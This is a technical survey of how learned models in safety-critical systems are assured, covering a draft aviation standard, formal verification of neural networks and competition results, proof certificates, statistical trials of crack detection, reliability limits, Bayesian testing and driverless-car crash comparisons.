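Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been drafting a joint standard to do for learned models what DO-178C does for conventional software. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as of August 2025. The draft treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, as a single unit called a machine learning constituent. Engineers derive the unit's requirements from those of the whole system, and the danger posed by a failure determines how much evidence they must produce. The first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and it leaves out information security and human factors.

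The draft separates validation of this unit, which checks whether its requirements are correct and complete, from verification, which checks whether the data sets and the trained model meet them. Validation has a narrower meaning here than in ASME's standards, where it requires a comparison with reality. A crack detector could pass the draft's verification and still fail in the plant if its requirements specified the wrong kinds of recording.

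Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluating the finished model. In meetings with the industry, the FAA has asked for evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and how the model behaves outside its operating domain.

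Experience in the nuclear industry gives this concern some support. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the case for any computer-based safety system to have two parts: evidence of excellent development and an independent assessment of the result. Adelard doubts that evidence of development can achieve as much for learned models. In conventional development, each stage reveals faults from earlier ones. Training is more experimental, and developers have little settled good practice to follow.

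Adelard is also pessimistic about the second part, and thinks testing alone is very unlikely to provide the necessary confidence. If a simple steel beam performs well with loads of 10 and 12 tonnes, an engineer can be confident about 11. But a network's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct results on two scans are much weaker evidence about a scan that lies between them.

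The FAA's emphasis still seems right for an independent checker. Good records can show that a developer was careful, but a careful developer can still produce a model that misses cracks, and only tests of the finished model measure how many it misses. The tests depend on process evidence too, because a laboratory needs to know the operating domain and the gaps in the training data to decide which specimens to make and to judge whether its results apply to the plant. The National Academies committee concluded more broadly that the safe use of machine learning will require new standards, stronger engineering practices and a change in research culture.

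Neither EASA nor the standards bodies yet treat learning assurance as sufficient for the most dangerous uses. The draft standard, aviation's first for learned models, covers systems only up to level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on guidance for levels A and B, which cover more dangerous uses. The standard is therefore meant for systems in which DO-178C requires little independent checking of conventional software.

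## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Tests of a finished network cover only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification closes this gap by proving a statement about every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. If f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs, the statement is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

The engineer chooses the sets X and Y. For the weld scanner, X might contain every scan that differs from one recording of a crack by at most 1 percent at each point, and Y every score high enough to mark the weld. A verification tool then proves that every input in X gives an output in Y, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

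Proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. The difficulty comes from the function that each layer applies to its sums, such as ReLU(z), which is the larger of z and 0.

### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a neural network's output y never exceeds 1. Even if a million random tests produced no larger value, an untested input still could.

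The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range contains every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the claim. The method bounds the two terms separately, but they depend on the same inputs, and the first can reach 1 only when the second is 0.

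Splitting the problem recovers this information. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. This method is called branch-and-bound. A tool calculates a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and tries again on each part.

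Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. If z = x₁ − x₂, the first term is at most (z + 1)/2 and the second is at most (−z + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and proves that y ≤ 1 without splitting. Bound propagation methods carry ranges or lines of this kind through the layers. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that their accuracy depends heavily on how they represent the set of possible values.

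Splitting can require a great deal of computation. A tool can halve the range of every input, which gives 4 boxes for the toy network and 32 for a network with five inputs, but far too many for an image. On large networks, tools usually split on whether the number entering a ReLU is positive or negative. 300 ReLUs give up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations, so a tool is practical only if its bounds settle huge numbers of them at once.

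### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than existing methods could. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. To prove a property, the solver searches for an input that breaks it. On the toy network, a search for an output of 1.5 might go as follows:

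1. The solver treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate unknowns, and at first requires only that the output is at least 0 and at least as large as the input.
2. Simplex finds values that fit, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, with an output of 0.75 from each ReLU.
3. Those outputs are wrong, because both ReLUs receive 0 and should return 0. The solver corrects one of them and uses simplex to restore the other constraints.
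4. If the corrections keep failing, the solver splits on whether that ReLU's input is positive or negative. When no case has a solution, no input can produce 1.5.

According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver is efficient in practice because it often doesn't have to split.

Katz and colleagues tried mathematical proof on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

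The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that the network does not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now resolved all 186 cases, within a limit of less than two minutes each. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Each failure comes with a specific encounter that violates the property, which engineers can examine to decide whether the network is dangerous there or the property is too strict.

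### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on cloud computers of similar cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. These are its results on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
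|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, for classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is more than 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network and about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers. Yet the winning tool left 77 questions about the vision transformers undecided, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy ones. No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign benchmark.

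In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argued that existing methods could not achieve provable guarantees, and proposed statistical ones instead. They thought formal verification was unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons. The VGGNet16 result weakens that argument, at least for limited changes to a single photograph. They also objected that machine learning usually lacks a specification to prove, a problem that faster tools don't solve.

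Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. One competition benchmark includes classifiers trained this way on small photographs. A network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range classified 83.5 percent of test photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of the test photographs, a tool could prove that no change of up to that size would alter the correct answer. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. A weld scanner that lost this much accuracy would be useless even with such proofs.

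### Aircraft braking distance

Proof is more attractive for a small surrogate with a clear safety requirement. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes such a case at Airbus. Engineers want onboard software to estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop, but physics models that do this tend to need too much memory and computing time. A surrogate that overestimates the distance may cause a needless warning, but one that underestimates it may let the aircraft run off the end of the runway. Engineers therefore need to prove that the network never gives a shorter distance than the physics model.

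Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, found a way to build this property into a network. They assume that the physics model is monotonic, meaning that its output never falls when an input such as speed rises. With invented figures and speed as the only input, the method works like this:

1. Divide the speeds into short ranges. At the ends of one range, 60 and 62 metres per second, the physics model gives 1,500 and 1,600 metres.
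2. Build a network without negative weights, using only activation functions that never decrease. Its output then can't fall when the speed rises.
3. Train the network until it gives at least 1,600 metres at 60 metres per second, and check that it does.
4. At any speed in the range, the network now gives at least 1,600 metres and the physics model gives at most 1,600.

Gauffriau and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft simulation with six inputs. They don't name the quantity the simulation calculates, but Ducoffe presents the same results in her talk on braking distance. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 units and overestimated only 65 percent of the time. The guaranteed network always overestimated, but its typical error was 309 units. It stores 17,088 numbers, few enough to fit on board the aircraft.

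That is a large loss of accuracy, and the proof may not be the main cause. A network trained on the correct values plus 300 had a typical error of 303 and never underestimated in 75,000 tests, though it had no guarantee. A smaller addition might also have worked, but the paper reports only this one. Shorter ranges would make the guaranteed network more accurate, but with six inputs, halving every range produces 64 times as many boxes.

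Ducoffe also describes a way to verify an ordinary network after training. Within each box, the physics model can't exceed its value at the top corner. A tool calculates a lower bound on the network's output in that box. If this bound is higher than the corner value, the network overestimates everywhere in the box. Where the bound is too loose, the tool splits the box without running the physics model again.

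An ordinary network might predict a shorter braking distance when conditions get worse. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where a braking-distance network violates monotonicity in this way. Engineers can use these bounds to judge how widespread the problem is, which a yes-or-no check wouldn't show. Ducoffe reported in an earlier talk that a monotonicity check on such a network took less than ten hours on a laptop.

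These proofs compare the network only with the physics model, so engineers still have to compare the network's predicted distances with real landings, as they would for any surrogate.

### From a proved property to a safe system

A correct proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. Making this connection is easier for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, than for the weld scanner. The scanner should mark every scan of a cracked weld, but nobody can mathematically define the set of all such scans.

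Engineers can prove properties that any safe network should have. A counterexample to one of these properties exposes a definite fault, but proving all of them doesn't establish that the network is safe. An independent checker can derive more properties from the hazards, without seeing the ones the developer chose.

For images, a proof's usefulness also depends on which changes it covers. Many benchmarks let every pixel change by a small amount, which poorly represents the effect of rain on a lens. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that for a self-driving car, robustness to contrast is less meaningful than robustness to weather.

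The usual approach is to describe a realistic change with a few numbers. For example, poor contact between an ultrasonic probe and a pipe might multiply every echo by the same factor, between 0.5 and 1. A verification tool then has only one number to vary, so it can consider large changes and still split the problem into smaller cases with little computation. Some physical changes remain hard to cover. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

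For more complicated changes, researchers put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. The proof holds for the generated images, so someone has to measure how closely these match real ones.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but deployed software rounds its results. If a network's true maximum is exactly 1, the installed version might return 1.0000001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for such borderline cases, no answer is valid on every implementation. Ducoffe warned in 2022 that the tools did not ensure that a property would still hold after engineers installed the network on board.

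A proof can allow for rounding by establishing the property with a margin. If the weld scanner marks scores of 0.500 or more, a proof that the exact score is at least 0.510 is enough, provided rounding on the instrument can't change a score by more than 0.005. Engineers have to establish the 0.005 limit for the deployed software. Some tools also include rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

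*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that network verification tools give guarantees about a single instant. But a controller's output affects its next input. To cover a whole journey, researchers start with a set of possible positions, bound the commands the network could give in those positions, use the equations of motion to bound the next positions, and repeat.

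The bounds can widen quickly. If each step overestimates their width by 5 percent and a controller issues 20 commands per second, they are about 19 times too wide after three seconds. A good controller counteracts this by steering the vehicle back towards its path, which shrinks the set of possible positions. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a taxiing aircraft steered by camera. When the starting positions were divided more coarsely, the older method's bounds extended beyond the taxiway, but improved methods still proved that the aircraft stayed on it. Emergency braking by camera is harder, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes that benchmark as open.

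Physics can sometimes simplify the proof. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. It also travels 1 metre between commands, which makes the braking limit 26 metres. If a tool proves that, at every speed, the network brakes fully before the distance to a stationary obstacle falls below the limit for that speed, the car will never hit the obstacle, however long it drives, provided the brakes and the distance measurement work as assumed. If the proof fails, a simpler runtime monitor could enforce the same limit.

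### Checking a proof without trusting the prover

Verification tools have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a false claim of proof is harder to detect.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but it lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

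A second tool gives some protection, but the two tools may share errors, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. SuperSimple, for example, calculates its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both.

A proof certificate offers a better check. It records the steps of the proof in enough detail for a separate, much simpler program to confirm them. For the toy network, the certificate could contain two cases:

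- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y = x₂ − x₁. Adding x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network or the stated set, and that the sums are right. For a larger network, the certificate also lists a multiplier for each inequality. Finding the cases and multipliers may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the prover can't make it accept a false proof. The checker can also be short enough for an engineer to read in full.

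An independent laboratory would need the network file, the property and the certificate. It would confirm that the file matches the installed network, write its own statement of the property from the safety requirement, and run its own checker. It wouldn't need to trust the developer or inspect the proving tool, which is useful when the tool is hard to review. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition and gave no wrong answers, is largely the work of an AI coding agent, and AI systems can now write long proofs quickly.

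Certificates can be very large because they must cover every case the prover considered. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require them, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. The laboratory and the prover must also interpret the property the same way. The competition's original file format had no precisely defined syntax, and tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar.

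## Statistical evidence about rare failures

Engineers cannot prove how many cracks the weld scanner will find, so they have to estimate this from trials on real cracks. The number of trials limits what they can claim.

### Twenty-nine cracks out of 29

If a model detects each crack independently with probability p, it finds all of n cracks with probability pⁿ. Suppose a plant accepts only models that find 29 out of 29 cracks. A model that detects 90 percent of cracks then has a 0.9²⁹ chance of being accepted, or about 4.7 percent, and a worse model has a smaller chance. Because this is below 5 percent, engineers say that finding all 29 demonstrates 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. A test with 28 cracks falls just short, because the same model would pass it about 5.2 percent of the time.

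If a model finds all 29 cracks in a trial of 29, the result demonstrates at least 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. NASA refers to this rule in its standard for inspecting flight hardware, and has also published guidance for trials with fewer than 29 flawed specimens. The rule applies to one target flaw size at a time, because large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones. To demonstrate 99 percent detection with the same confidence, a model has to find 299 cracks out of 299.

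*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) reviews the accepted definition of a confidence level. The confidence level describes how often the test would pass a bad model, not the probability that a model which passed is good, which also depends on which models people submit. If every developer submitted a model that detects 85 percent of cracks, a few would pass by luck, and every model that passed would fall short of 90 percent. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A developer whose model detects exactly 90 percent has an even chance of passing at least once in about 15 attempts, so the plant needs to know about failed attempts.

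A model could also find all 29 cracks by marking every scan as cracked. Gilliam and colleagues note that standards for detectors often limit the probability of false alarms too. That probability is cheaper to test because sound welds are easy to obtain.

The rule is hard on good models. The scanner in the hypothetical plant detects 95 percent of cracks, but it would find 29 out of 29 only 23 percent of the time. A larger trial can allow some misses and still demonstrate 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence:

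| Misses allowed | Cracks needed | Chance that the 95 percent scanner passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% |

The Box software tested for the US nuclear regulator found 37 of 40 flaws. It would have failed this standard, although its true detection rate may be above 90 percent.

The plant's managers need to know whether the scanner misses fewer cracks than the analysts, who find 92 percent. If the scanner finds 95 percent, a trial would need about 450 cracks to have a four in five chance of demonstrating the improvement. A much smaller trial could not reliably distinguish this difference from luck.

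The inspection trials also have to be independent. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* illustrates this with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing an ace is 4/52, but if the first card is an ace and nobody puts it back, the chance on the next draw falls to 3/51. Inspection trials may not be independent if a laboratory scans five cracks from many angles to produce 29 recordings, because the model might detect a crack in all of its recordings or in none. In that case, a model that detects 90 percent of cracks would pass with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

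### Blind trials in the nuclear industry

European nuclear operators already have a procedure for testing inspection systems. The procedure, described in the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), combines practical trials with a technical justification, which documents the evidence that the system can find the required flaws. The methodology now lists a recommended practice for systems that include learned models, ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021).

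A conventional qualification usually has two sets of trials. Open trials, on specimens whose flaws the inspectors know, check that the procedure works. Blind trials then check whether the inspectors can apply it. With a learned model, the software makes many of the judgements that an inspector would otherwise make, so ENIQ recommends a single blind trial to check both the procedure and its application. The developer must not know the details of the trial data in advance.

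The developer also has to freeze the model before the trial so that it stops learning. The data for training, monitoring training and final qualification are separate sets, and the technical justification has to consider how independent they are. ENIQ expects the justification to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning than it would for a conventional system.

An organisation called the qualification body sets the pass criteria. It could, for example, require the model to find every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws, which the model can miss and still pass, to show how much margin it has.

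The 29-crack rule treats the cracks as a random sample of those the model will have to detect, whereas in ENIQ's trials qualification bodies deliberately include some worst-case flaws, such as ones at an angle that returns little sound. If a conventional system finds these, engineers can argue from physics that it will also find easier ones. But a learned model might miss a crack that an inspector would consider obvious, because its training data contained few like it. ENIQ therefore suggests treating under-represented types of flaw as worst cases too. This is sensible, but the qualification body can do it only if it knows what was in the training data.

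### One failure in a billion hours

A trial on a few hundred cracks is expensive but possible. The failure rates required of some aircraft systems are much harder to demonstrate. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, engineers therefore need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 82 years to accumulate that many hours.

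In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered two ways to shorten the testing. One is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, the probability that one program failed on an input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and extended it to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the trend continued that far beyond the data, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

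The other way is to run the tests faster than real time, which helps when a system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 16 days of testing for the same target. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and its computer usually can't process them much faster than that. The weld scanner could be tested faster than real time, since a computer could process hundreds of thousands of recorded scans in a day, but there are too few known cracks to test it on.

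In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined testing alongside other evidence, including redundant designs and good engineering practice. They argued that each kind of evidence runs into limits as the dependability requirement becomes stricter. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but that claim can still be several orders of magnitude too weak.

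Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. They also acknowledge that faster computers have made very long series of simulated tests feasible. At one second per test, 1,000 computers could run three billion tests in 35 days.

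But then other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment simulates the plant correctly and recognises every wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator is so unrealistic that its results mean nothing, and that the system would then fail once in 10,000 demands. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, to the average probability of failure. This is 1,000 times the target, and running more tests on the same simulator can't reduce it.

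Engineers disagree about what to do when they can't demonstrate that a system meets a requirement. Some reject failure probabilities for software and want better development practices instead. Others argue that aviation authorities are right to certify software without demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because nobody can demonstrate it. The airlines' good safety record gives that view some support, but the record came from aircraft already in service, so it couldn't have justified certifying a new kind of system before it flew. Littlewood and Strigini would rather state openly how much confidence the evidence justifies. Society could then decide whether to accept the uncertainty, keep the system out of service or set a less strict requirement at first.

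### Starting with some confidence

The three-billion-hour figure does not account for anything engineers know about a system before the test begins. Assessors can include this knowledge by using Bayesian inference, in which they express their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete prior distribution usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify, and that the conclusions depend heavily on them when the test produces few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to specify much less, such as their confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with what they specified.

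Suppose assessors have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a good rate g, and want to show that it is no higher than a required rate r. The calculation has three steps:

1. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly g. Of all the good rates, this is the least likely to survive a long test, so a clean result supports it least.
2. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above r. Of all the unacceptable rates, this is the most likely to survive the test unnoticed.
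3. After T hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is acceptable = θe^(−gT) / (θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT))

If r is one failure in a billion hours and g is one in ten billion, 95 percent confidence requires the following amounts of testing.

| Initial confidence in the good rate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.27 billion |
| 80% | 1.73 billion |
| 90% | 0.83 billion |
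| 94% | 0.21 billion |
| 95% | None |

Assessors who start out 50 percent confident that the system meets the target need slightly more testing than the conventional three billion hours, because the method guards against the worst case. Those who start at 90 percent need 830 million hours, which is still 95,000 years. Testing is practical for this target only when assessors already have almost all the confidence they need before it begins.

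The method therefore doesn't refute Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini for such extreme targets. It does show that somebody has to justify the initial 90 percent. For a short conventional program, a proof of correctness and a long record with similar systems might do this. A new neural network has neither a complete specification nor much of a record, so its assessors would have less evidence to use.

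The method is more useful for moderate targets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that assessors who already have fairly high confidence in a driverless vehicle could reduce the required test mileage to a feasible amount. Vehicles sometimes fail in trials, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) includes a version of the method that allows for this. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider tests in which one failure makes the next more or less likely.

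Assessors can also make a more limited claim by predicting the chance of failure in the near future instead of the long-run failure rate. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a system has no dangerous faults, and it has run for a million hours without failing. Even on the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 hours is only about 0.4 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that uses this kind of prediction to plan deployment in stages. A company starts with limited operation, which limits the harm if the assessors were wrong, and each period without a failure justifies a longer one. This approach manages uncertainty but does not demonstrate safety before release, so the public still bears some risk during these stages.

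### Driverless cars

Road vehicles are a good test of these arguments because they have now driven distances that once looked impractical. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

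That target is far easier than the aviation one, because 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours rather than three billion. With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors would need only 76 million miles if they were already 90 percent sure that the cars caused a tenth as many deaths as human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where it operates. It adjusts the human crash rates to reflect where its taxis drive most, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others.

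| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals were calculated with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, using crash numbers derived from Waymo's rounded results. They leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate, which is small because the rate is based on billions of miles. The serious-injury row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, but even with eight crashes the reduction would be 86 percent.

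These intervals account only for chance, and the comparison has other weaknesses. People don't report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without that correction, which the other two rows don't use, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the exact benefit depend on a judgement about missing data. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for measuring the taxis' effect on today's roads, but it doesn't show whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

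Waymo did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, separately studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent.

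This range doesn't reflect all the judgements the IIHS researchers had to make. Companies report even small scrapes, while people often don't report damage at all, so the researchers decided for each driverless crash whether a typical driver would have called the police. They kept only 22 percent of the 736 public-road crashes they reviewed from all companies. Mistakes in these decisions could change the result somewhat, but the cars would do as badly as human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes.

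The size of the benefit is less certain in individual cities. IIHS found a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but they cover a later period and more serious crashes, so the two results don't contradict each other. IIHS also relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't provide theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that current data collection wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

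Together, the two studies give strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They can't yet settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, so at most about three of its crashes can have been fatal, but that limit is no lower than the expected number. Even if there had been only one death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do that well about 20 percent of the time. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, since it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

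### When service differs from the trials

All these calculations assume that the trials represent the conditions in service, that the system stays the same, and that someone recognises every failure. A larger sample doesn't make any of these assumptions more likely to be true.

The first assumption fails when there is data shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in service. Suppose the weld scanner detects 95 percent of cracks in pipes with thin walls but only 60 percent in thick ones, and the laboratory tested it only on thin pipes. If the plant then uses it in an area where 20 of every 100 cracks are in thick pipes, it finds 76 of the 80 cracks in thin pipes and 12 of the 20 in thick ones, an overall rate of 88 percent. The 12 missed cracks have an expected cost of £240,000, compared with £160,000 for analysts who miss eight. Testing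 the scanner on another thousand thin pipes would make the 95 percent estimate more precise but would not reveal the lower rate in thick pipes.

Separate trials for each condition can help. If the laboratory tests thin and thick pipes separately, the plant can weight the two detection rates to match its own pipes. Waymo similarly adjusts the human crash rate for location. But each group needs enough cracks, so four bands of wall thickness would need 116 cracks under the simplest rule. Engineers also need data on each condition. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, for example, because it lacks the human mileage for each hour. Its present cities also get almost no snow, so its record gives little information about driving in snow.

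The second assumption is that the system stays the same. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so it reflects their average performance rather than that of the latest version. After an update to any model, it is also uncertain how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

The third assumption, that someone recognises every failure, is a particular problem for the weld scanner. Analysts look only at the scans it marks, so they find false alarms quickly but normally don't find missed cracks. If the number of missed cracks doubled, nobody would notice unless a pipe leaked or someone examined unmarked welds by another method.

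ENIQ suggests watching false alarms for this reason. It expects a model to perform worse on data unlike its training data, and most scans show sound metal, so the extra mistakes should appear first as false alarms. In the hypothetical plant, the scanner normally wrongly marks 300 of 9,900 sound welds as defective. If conditions stayed the same, chance would usually change this number by no more than about 35 between inspections, so a jump to 400 would be a clear warning.

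However, some changes would reduce false alarms. Thick steel weakens all the echoes, so the scanner might give lower scores to cracked and sound welds alike. It would then mark fewer sound welds but miss more cracks. Plant staff who watched only for an increase would think the scanner had improved. A sudden fall in false alarms should therefore prompt an investigation too.

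## How far a decision relies on the model

Reliance on a model means what would happen if the model were wrong and nothing else caught the error. If a model misses a crack, the miss can be harmless in one plant and cause a leak in another, depending on how people use the model's output. To judge reliance, a checker has to examine both the model and everything around it that could catch a mistake.

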